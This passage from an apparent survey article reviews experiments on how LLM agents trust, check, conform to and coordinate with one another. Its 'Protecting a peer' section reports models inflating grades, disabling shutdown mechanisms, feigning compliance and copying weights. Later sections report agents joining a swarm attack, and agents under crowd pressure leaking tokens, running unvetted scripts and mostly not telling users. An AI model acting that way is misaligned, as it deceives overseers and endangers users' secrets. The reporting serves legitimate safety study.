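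Simple counting could explain some of this. An agent could estimate the chance that D will be wrong as (failures + 1) / (games + 2), a standard formula that starts from even odds. Averaged over the games in the table, the estimate is 0.42 if D failed in games 1 and 2, and 0.39 if it failed in games 1 and 5, because an earlier second failure raises the estimate in more games. The formula puts all six schedules in the same order as Opus's shares, from 0.51 for three early failures down to 0.19 for none. It does not fit the results for Sonnet, which reacted strongly to adjacent failures and hardly at all to separate ones.

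D could win back trust only through its record, whereas most agents could also apologise. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models act after apologising. They told two agents running on the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, let each apologise, and then asked both for their next move. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had cheated it, but went on defecting even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, agents could take on part of the other's penalty as compensation. When one side had cheated, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Claude or Mistral. Each trial stopped after that one move, so we don't know whether the repaired cooperation would have lasted.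 The results suggest that an agent should see how a partner behaves before accepting its apology.

### What trust was worth

GPT-5.1 scored highest on every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent when D never failed to 2.60 when it failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. On the schedules with failures, GPT-5.1's agents made 1.87 checks per game, and 84.4% of the agents survived. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents made 5.61 checks per game, and 43.8% survived.

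Random elimination caused 99% of the deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents, who kept checking while nobody volunteered. It was also the main cause of death for every other model, including GPT-5.1, where it caused 68%. Out of every 100 GPT-5.1 agents, about 5 died from a wrong password and 11 from elimination, compared with fewer than 1 and about 56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's extra caution avoided about four deaths from wrong passwords but led to about 45 more from delay.

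Chen concludes that forcing agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. This is right where delay is harmful, but how much checking is best depends on the rules. In this game, a wrong password kills only the volunteer and the others can try again, while every idle round kills somebody. If one wrong answer could ruin the whole group, a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash might do better. Indecision may not be the only reason nobody volunteered. The volunteer takes all the risk for no extra reward, so an agent can gain by leaving the job to somebody else.

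Among the other models, those that learned to trust did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 3.44 when D never failed, more than either Claude model, although it had barely adjusted its checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 in those conditions, almost the same as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet scored only 3.08 with a reliable D but never fell below 2.40. The best model for a team would therefore depend on how many failures it expects.

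### Other reasons to check less

Opus made 2.11 to 2.59 checks per game on the schedules where D sometimes failed, compared with 1.33 when D was always right. Learning to save coins would not by itself explain this difference. It may still explain part of the original drop in checks, since the total includes checks on A, B and C, who were presumably good at simple arithmetic as well.

A model might also be cautious or careless by default. Comparing it with a memoryless copy controls for this, because the copy has the same tendency.

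It is harder to separate trust from simple updating on evidence. An agent could estimate how often D is right and stop checking when a check is no longer worthwhile, and its behavior would look the same. But if trust means relying on a partner because of what one believes about it, this is how a sensible agent comes to trust. Chen makes no claim about what goes on inside the models and describes trust as "revealed restraint".

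How often an agent checks its partner does not show whether it checked at the right times. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which cites Chen's work, tests newer models in 324 scenarios with known probabilities and costs, so the best choice at each step can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3%. In 32 scenarios, testing a partner cost more than it was worth, but Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it.

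Sonnet 5 also missed chances to learn about its partners. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was to divide the work in a slightly less efficient way that revealed how good a partner was. Sonnet 5 chose the immediately more efficient division in 14 of them. A model can therefore check too much and still not learn enough about its partners. Chu and Huang conclude that the frequency of checking alone doesn't adequately measure whether trust is well calibrated.

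Chen's experiment is also small, with ten runs for each failure schedule and five with a reliable D, so Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. A, B and C always run on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.1 would treat a teammate running on Claude. The findings apply only to the six model versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

The most important limit is that D follows a script, so its failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching. Perret and colleagues simulated exploiters that misbehave exactly when the checking stops, and compared them to an AI system that behaves well until its overseers relax. The schedule with failures in games 4 and 5 comes closest to this, since D has a good record by then, but those failures are still set in advance and D becomes reliable again afterward.

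### A partner whose identity is never in doubt

In the escape room, the fourth part of the password always belongs to D. Nobody else can answer under D's name, and D cannot come back as a newcomer after a failure, so the other agents can recognize D without any effort. To judge D, they only have to remember what happened to the fourth part, which their running summary carries from one game to the next. They do not rely on gossip about D, as agents in some donation games do, or on a label describing what kind of agent D is.

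Even with fixed identities, agents do not always act on what they know about one another. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five parties negotiate 20 different deals. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, and after each one the agents updated a trust score for every other party. In the main setting, by the fifth negotiation, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But giving the agents these scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Some agents rejected deals they could have accepted because they assumed the saboteur's vote would block them, although a deal needed only four of the five votes. When agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast also received explicit advice on how to use the scores, they reached agreement 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points more often in one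 of the two settings.

A record can lose its value if it is attached to the wrong name. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents questions to answer together, though only two of the six held useful evidence. A selection algorithm, separate from the language models, learned whom each agent should consult. The agents then began a second set of questions with the algorithm's records intact, erased, or shuffled among the agents' names. The researchers measured how far each agent's choices fell short of its best available partner. With agents running on Qwen3-32B, the total shortfall was 49.4 with the correct records and 53.3 with either no records or shuffled ones, even though the shuffle happened to leave about a third of the two useful agents' records under the name of a useful agent. On Gemma 4, the difference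 between correct and shuffled records was too small to be sure of. The correct records did not measurably improve the final answers on either model.

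## Labels and copies: trust in agents said to be one's own kind

The agents in the escape room learned about one another from experience. Agents meeting for the first time have no such experience, but they may have a label that identifies the other agent as a teammate, a model from the same family, or simply another AI. Several experiments show that models treat such labels as a reason to trust, although anyone can write one. Copies of one model are a special case, because there is an argument that they should cooperate even if they have never dealt with each other.

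### Repeating the mistakes of one's own group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the agents giving it are labelled as the model's own kind. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the room give an obviously wrong answer.

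The experiment used 12 open-weight models and nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, along with the answers of seven other participants, all scripted to give the same wrong answer without explanation. When the participants had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

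The researchers then added one sentence to the model's instructions that assigned it to a group, and put a group label beside each participant's answer. They tried meaningless groups (Blue and Green), AI assistants versus humans, and the model's own family versus OpenAI's GPT models.

| Labels | Switched when the majority was its own kind | Switched when the majority was the other kind |
|---|---|---|
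| Group Blue / Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI / human | 17.4% | 11.8% (no significant change) |
| Own model family / GPT | 16.4% (no significant change) | 6.9% |

Labelling participants as AI or human produced the strongest favouritism, 4.1 percentage points above the rate without labels. But it also produced the smallest gap between the two groups, 5.6 points compared with 12.2 for the colors, because the models barely discounted human majorities. Soffer and colleagues suggest either that training teaches models to take human input seriously or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human. The AI label raised the rate only one point more than a meaningless color did, so the result is weak evidence of special solidarity among AIs.

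The labels also changed how models reacted to a participant who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut how often people went along with the group from about 32% to 5.5%. The models ignored a correct ally from the majority's own group. They followed the wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time, when the majority was labeled as their own kind and the ally as an outsider. So a human who correctly objects to the verdict of several AI reviewers could make another AI more likely to accept it.

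Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected. Their rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups became too small to distinguish from chance. Many current agents reason before they act, although operators sometimes limit reasoning to save money.

Safety labels had a larger effect than most of the group labels. Models that did not reason first followed wrong participants 19.6% of the time when those participants were labeled safety-aligned, compared with 6.2% when they were labeled not safety-aligned. Any agent could claim to be safety-aligned, and the model cannot check this from inside its conversation.

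### Small preferences that add up

In Soffer's experiment, each model answered once and never met the participants again. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) studied repeated interactions. In each simulation, 20 agents took a total of 500 turns. On each turn, a program picked one agent to act and another at random as its target. The acting agent could compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise.

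Fixed rules set how much each action changed the agents' trust scores for one another, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating added 0.20, for example, and criticizing subtracted 0.15. Agents saw their own scores for the others before they acted, so an early compliment could lead to more favors later.

The agents were split evenly between two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. When agents could not see their partners' labels, their trust in the two groups differed by at most 0.008. Showing the labels made them trust their own group more, by between 0.014 and 0.100 depending on the model, and the gap was still growing when the simulations ended.

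The agents complimented and cooperated with their own group more, and more often stayed neutral towards the other group, but they did not become more hostile to it. Agents running on Llama 3.1, for example, chose compliments about 85% of the time overall, but the rate was 11.9 percentage points higher when the target was in their own group. An auditor who counted only the types of action would miss this bias, because detecting it requires a log that also shows who received each action.

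The size of the trust gap depends on Lee's scoring rules, so it doesn't predict what would happen in a real network. The unequal treatment itself came from the models and appeared in all six that Lee tested. These models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked how such a bias could divide a whole population. They simulated 100 simple learning programs that exchange yes-or-no opinions. After each message, the receiver updates its opinion and its trust in the sender. Trust rises when the receiver agrees with the message. To represent prejudice, the researchers add a number *b* to the perceived agreement if the sender has the same label as the receiver and subtract it if not.

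Suppose a receiver mildly agrees with a message, with a perceived agreement of 0.5, and *b* is 1. If the message comes from the receiver's own group, the agreement becomes 1.5 and trust rises. If it comes from the other group, the agreement becomes −0.5 and trust falls, even though the receiver agreed with the message.

Without prejudice, the population still split into two camps, but by opinion, unrelated to the labels. With enough prejudiced members and a large enough *b*, the camps matched the labels. At very high *b*, agents trusted their own group regardless of its opinions.

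To check the updating rules, Caticha and colleagues measured how a language model's opinion and trust changed after it read a message. Its opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. The simulated populations contained no language models, so this supports the rules for a single exchange but not the prediction that a group of real agents would divide as the simulated populations did.

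### Knowing who is on the team

Labels can also help a group work together. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten were operators of an influence campaign whose task was to promote a political candidate and a hashtag to the other 40, which stood in for ordinary users.

In one setting the operators knew only the goal. In another they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the most organised setting, the operators met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed their results and agreed on a strategy. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds.

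| | Goal only | Teammates known | Planning together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of their comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Average re-shares of an operator's post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Telling the operators who their teammates were increased their support for one another as much as joint planning did, but joint planning increased the campaign's reach more. Even when they didn't know who their teammates were, the operators re-shared one another's posts most of the time, presumably because they were all promoting the same candidate.

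The operators risked little by supporting their teammates, since re-sharing a post takes almost no effort. They also had no reason to doubt the list, because the researchers wrote it. In a real campaign, an outsider who got onto the list would probably receive the same support as everyone else.

### Should copies cooperate?

Two agents that run on the same model, with the same instructions and information, are likely to make the same choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that this is itself a reason to cooperate, even with a partner one will never meet again. He called the idea superrationality.

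In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator scores 5, and the cooperator scores 0. But two players who are certain to make the same choice can only score 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so both should cooperate. Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The argument does not need perfect copies. Suppose that a player expects its twin to make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. Its expected scores are

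cooperate: 3*p*

defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Causal decision theorists, who judge a choice by what it brings about, reject this calculation. The twin makes its own choice, and nothing the player does now can change it. If the twin cooperates with some probability *q*, the scores are

cooperate: 3*q*

defect: 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*.

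Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever the value of *q*. The player's decision to cooperate may be evidence that its twin will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the twin to do so. The philosopher David Lewis held that defecting is rational no matter how alike the two players are.

Defenders of Hofstadter's argument can answer that twins who reason as he does get 3 points each, while twins who reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can reply that a player with a cooperative twin is lucky but would still have scored more by defecting.

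The two sides disagree much less about what an operator should do if it runs both copies, because an operator that writes one set of instructions for two agents does cause both choices. If the instructions make each agent cooperate independently with probability *r*, each agent's expected score is 1 + 3*r* − *r*² points. This rises from 1 point when they never cooperate to 3 when they always do, so even a causal theorist would tell the copies to cooperate. This reasoning fails when the copies belong to different operators, because each operator controls only one agent and may instruct it to exploit the other.

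Real instances are also rarely exact twins. They have read different messages and may have different roles, and their output is usually partly random. An agent would therefore have to estimate how closely its choice matches the other's. It would also have to know that the other is a copy.

### Telling models that they face themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tests whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In most of its games, two models play for 20 rounds. Each model receives 10 points per round and puts any number of them into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each contributed point returns only 0.8 points to its giver, but if both players contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

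The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told each player to put the common good first or to maximise its own score, or gave it no instructions beyond the rules.

When both players had instructions to pursue the common good, being told that they faced themselves made all four models contribute less on average, by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. Models that reasoned as Hofstadter recommends should not have contributed less. All four contributed more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points, when both players had instructions to be selfish.

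This pattern was sensitive to the prompts. In those games, Long and Teplica asked for the models' reasoning and repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. Sonnet 4 occasionally commented on the repetition. When they reworded the instructions and dropped the reminders and the request for reasoning, most of the effects shrank to less than one point. With two selfish players, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 still contributed slightly more when they thought they faced themselves, but Llama 4 and Qwen3 contributed less.

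In the last experiment, the label was true because four instances of the same model played together with the same instructions. Sonnet 4, instructed to pursue the common good, now contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told its partners were copies. Qwen3 did the same when instructed to be selfish, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. Across the four models and three kinds of instruction, 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

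Telling models that a partner is a copy changes what they do, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the instructions and even the wording. The models seldom explained how the claim affected them. When they mentioned it, they tended to note that the other player had similar reasoning abilities, which could be a reason to expect either cooperation or clever cheating.

Models also cannot reliably recognise a copy on their own. Long and Teplica discuss work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can distinguish their own writing from that of other models and of people, and that better recognition went along with a stronger preference for their own text. But when Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own earlier answers to a question, no model did so consistently. The models seemed to pick the best answer, regardless of which model had written it.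 An agent that relies on style could therefore mistake a different model that writes good answers for a copy of itself.

### Protecting a peer

Models sometimes protect other models against the wishes of the people they work for. A team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song gave models ordinary tasks that, if done honestly, would lead to another model being shut down. In one task described in a later replication, the model had to grade a peer's work, and the peer would be removed if the grade was low. The models learned from files or notes how they had worked with the peer before, but nobody told them to protect it.

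Potter and colleagues report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that all eight models they tested protected peers in some cases. The models inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply, or copied the peer's weights to another server. They did this more often for peers that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for peers that had been uncooperative. Song told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.

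The replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect in five of the models but found that it was not loyalty to AIs. When the researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, the four models they tested protected the human about as much. This is some evidence against the idea that AIs side with their own kind, although protecting somebody from harm is different from following their answer.

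A model can protect a peer without trusting it, since protecting the peer doesn't require relying on it. But this protection still matters for trust within a group, because agents can only use a shared record if those who write it are honest. A model that gives a failing peer a passing grade misleads everyone who later relies on that grade.

### Twenty-four agents and a secret

In November 2026, the company AE Studio tested whether a group of agents could talk a newcomer into giving up a secret. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, the test was inspired by the swarm of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board at that time and that 700 of them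 joined the attack.

AE Studio gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a private token they were explicitly told to keep secret. The agents could also visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get it, a newcomer had to post its token and run an installation script from the forum. The nine models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to HeadTopics in *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*.

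In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. It is unclear from the news reports whether the ordinary forum also asked for the token. If it didn't, agents may have posted the token more often because someone demanded it, not because they deferred to a crowd of other agents.

An agent that runs a stranger's script without checking it is trusting the stranger, but one that posts its token may just be making a bad trade, giving up the secret for help with its task. The threat of being replaced by another agent if they failed raised the share of agents that ran the script from 19% to 34%.

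OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Content filters at Google and Anthropic cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

In 49 further runs, the instructions did not mention the forum, but 80% of the agents opened it and 59% signed up. Three posted the token and five ran the script.

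One attacker could run twenty-four agents that all support a request and appear to be independent. This is a Sybil attack, and a newcomer that judges a group by its size has no defense against it. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, recommends keeping secrets where the agent cannot reach them, so that their safety doesn't depend on how well it judges strangers.

Operators might not find out about a leak unless they ask. Of the 43 agents that handed over the token, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when questioned.

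## The naming game and majority-following: agreement without trust

Some group choices have no right answer, such as what to call a folder or which of two equally good file formats to use. All that matters is that everyone chooses the same thing. Researchers have tested whether language models can reach this kind of agreement without a leader, in groups whose members know almost nothing about one another.

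### Matching a stranger's choice

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.

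Each agent sees the rules, its score and a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices and the points. The record does not identify the partners, and the prompt does not mention a larger group. The paper's example prompt describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2", so an agent would read its meetings with five strangers as a history with one partner.

Matches are rare at first because the agents choose different letters. But agents tend to keep a letter that worked and drop one that failed. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 70B agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore matches more often, and agents that failed with other letters tend to switch to it.

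With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Each agent has one or two meetings per round on average. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents needed about as many rounds as small ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later ran the game with 12 models. Those that reached a convention did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple programs in the classical version of the game.

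### A preference that no single agent had

A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory, choosing between the letters Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet split 26 to 14.

The preference for M came from how Llama 3.1 agents reacted after failing with both names. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased model would return to the first name equally often in both cases. By the third meeting, agents chose M about 56% of the time, and the gap grew with further meetings until no agent chose Q. Testing only an agent's first choice would not have revealed this bias.

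### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with the same letter and added a committed minority of agents that always choose the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that made all the other agents switch.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
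| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%, but models do not seem to share that figure. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* could estimate a threshold for seven of its 12 models. Two of the seven switched at 20%, and the other five needed 30% or more.

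Committed agents benefit from not being recognised. An agent that has had three mismatches cannot tell whether it met three different partners or the same stubborn one three times. If it could, it might use Q with the few agents that insist on it and M with everybody else. Because it can't, each mismatch looks like a sign that the whole group is changing. A single operator could also supply the whole minority through a Sybil attack.

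### Choosing from a list

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed both the memory and the reward in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, August 2026). Half the agents start with the letter k and half with z. At each step, the program picks an agent at random and shows it every other agent's current letter, listed under random names. The agent replies with the letter it wants to support. It does not see its own earlier choice, and nothing in the prompt tells it to follow the majority.

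Many models followed the majority anyway. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always ended up agreeing, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, according to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. One formula describes how all ten models behaved. Let *m* be the lead of k over z, meaning the share of agents that support k minus the share that support z. The probability that an agent chooses k is

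P(k) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β*m*)).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. If β is 0, the agent picks either option with equal probability whatever the others do, and if β is large, it almost always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbors.

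Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support k, so *m* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses k with probability 55%, which is less than the current 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 2, the probability is 69% and the lead tends to grow. Once 69% of agents support k, the next agents choose it with a probability of about 82%. The dividing line is β = 1 because tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m* when the lead is small, so the lead is multiplied by roughly β each time every agent has chosen once.

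A majority force above 1 produces a majority, but unanimity takes more. Even if all the others support k, an agent still chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 1.8% when β is 2. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at any time, and before long there is a moment with none. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and it would take a very rare coincidence for all of them to come round at once. Full agreement is therefore realistic only if the expected number of dissenters, *N*e^(−2β) in a group of *N*, is below about one. That means

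β > ½ ln *N*,

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000.

### How large a group can agree

A larger group needs a stronger majority force to agree, but in most of the models the force weakened as the list grew longer. Each model therefore has a critical group size, above which full agreement is practically impossible. According to ScienceAlert, this size is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

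All these models date from the first half of 2024. In the study, more capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so current models may have higher limits. A group past its limit may still mostly agree. In the example with 1,000 agents and a majority force (β) of 2, about 98% of the agents support the same letter at any moment. The group drifts back towards an even split only if β falls below 1.

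The researchers compared these limits with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate of how many people can hold together as a group without formal rules. The University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, puts the limit at 150 to 200 for people and about 1,000 for the best models tested.

Comparing the agents' limit to Dunbar's number is misleading. Dunbar's number depends on how many individuals a person can know and keep track of, whereas the agents in this experiment did not keep track of anyone. Each read a fresh list of random names, and changing every name on it would have made no difference. Their limit reflects how closely a model follows the majority in a long list.

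### When size alone changes the result

In the naming game, groups become more predictable as they grow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents choose between two words with a social meaning, such as "White" and "African". Calling a language model for every move of a very large group would cost too much, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings. Simple programs then played the game using these probabilities, and their results closely matched those of real model calls. This allowed groups of up to a million agents, as Quadir reports for City St George's, University of London.

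With GPT-4o's probabilities, groups of 3 agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically 100%. The model, words and rules stayed the same. Group size could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can determine the outcome, but in a large one luck averages out and the outcome depends on a slight bias in how the model reacts to its record. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents may therefore not predict what a thousand will do.

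Two differences help explain why large groups had less trouble agreeing in the naming game than in the majority experiment. Each agent sees its last five meetings whatever the size of the group, so its task does not get harder as the group grows. And once all five meetings show the same word, most models hardly ever try the other one. However, Flint and colleagues found that large Llama 3.1 groups failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs. They tested only groups in which all agents ran on the same model and any two agents could meet.

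### Agreement that outlasts its cause

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), agents chose between opinions, so the models were no longer indifferent between the options. The team tested nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels. The agents again had no memory and saw a list of everybody's choices. Each agent on the list got a new random name at every step, so no agent kept an identity from one choice to the next.

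To allow for a model's own leaning, the formula adds a number *h* to the lead:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

If the majority force is strong enough, a group that starts on the side its members would not choose individually can stay there. With β = 2, this can happen when the leaning is weaker than about 0.27, as it was for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

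Outsiders can push a group to that side. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that favored gender self-identification over biological sex classification. After they removed the stubborn agents, the group kept the new opinion. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents could move a group only while they were present. For the most vulnerable combinations of model and opinion, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough.

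No agent remembered any of this. Each agent read the list before choosing, and its choice then updated the list, so replacing every agent with a fresh instance at each step would not have changed the result. If a stable group only has to keep agreeing after its members are gone, this one is very stable, although none of its members knows any other. But the group depends entirely on the list representing its members' opinions fairly. As De Marzo and colleagues point out, agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can pass for a majority.

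### Why agreeing is not cooperating

The naming game leaves an agent nothing to gain by cheating. Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose M with probability *p*. Its expected scores are

choose M: 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

choose Q: 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*.

M is better whenever *p* is above one half, so an agent does best by choosing whatever its partner is more likely to choose. Once everybody uses M, an agent that switches to Q gets −50 instead of 100, so the convention holds without anybody punishing those who break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player that breaks mutual cooperation scores 5 instead of 3.

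When an agent guesses wrong in the naming game, it and its partner lose the same number of points, so neither has a reason to want a wrong guess. Flint Ashery and colleagues nonetheless observed that agents sometimes treated a partner as an opponent, accepting a loss to lower the partner's score.

De Marzo told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Agents working on a shared project would also have to divide the work, learn what the others know and resist the majority when it is wrong. A thousand agents might quickly settle on a format for their code reviews, because each gains by using the same format as the rest. They might still not read the code, because each gains by leaving that effort to the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

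## AI Village and Emergence World: named agents living together for weeks or months

The agents in the naming game could not tell one partner from another. But two other projects give agents fixed names, a shared history and the same neighbors every day. AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest, has kept one group going since April 2025. Emergence World, built by the New York start-up Emergence AI, places groups of ten agents in simulated towns for about two weeks at a time.

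### A village that opens on weekdays

AI Village started with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours, according to Kozobarich, an outside observer who wrote about the project in the Asterisk essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they all talk in a group chat. AI Digest gives them a new goal every week or so, such as selling merchandise or organising an event.

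Agents in the AI Village can identify one another by name. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, AI Digest adds an agent whenever a leading developer releases a new model. Agents generally go by the names of their models, so Claude Opus 4.6 joined Claude Opus 4.5 instead of replacing it under the same name. An agent that has learned what to expect from Opus 4.5 will therefore not find a different model using that name.

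AI Digest also sets the Village's hours and goals, keeps the chat log and pays about $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure. Agents mostly leave when a developer shuts their model down, though AI Digest has retired a few that struggled with the software or kept disrupting others. The Village is a stable group, but its members have not had to maintain it themselves.

### What gets lost when a memory is shortened

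Each agent in the Village writes its own memory file. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or chat messages, the agent notes what it wants to keep. The software adds the note to the file and starts a new session, in which the agent sees the file and some recent events. When the file grows too long, the agent has to condense it.

Some facts disappear when agents rewrite their notes. Binksmith mentions that an agent may stop noting that it has a Twitter account and never post there again. Kozobarich describes a loss that is harder to correct, in which the agent keeps a note such as "I verified before reporting" but loses the doubts behind it. During a session, the agent can check such a claim against its action log. After several rewrites, it has only the conclusion and treats it as settled.

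This is an obstacle to lasting relations because an agent's opinion of a partner is also a conclusion. Suppose one agent delivers a file late because its computer crashed, and its partner notes both facts. If the partner keeps only "delivers late" when it next rewrites its notes, it will have recorded an accident as a character flaw, with no sign that the judgment needs checking. Publishing a hash of the notes would not help, because they are supposed to change with every rewrite. Other agents that remember the same events might help, and in a project called OpenLife, agents vouch for one another's memories.

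### A game with hidden saboteurs

AI Digest asked the agents to build a role-playing game while some of them sabotaged it. Every day, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die. Those that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the game's code, and the others could vote out a suspect.

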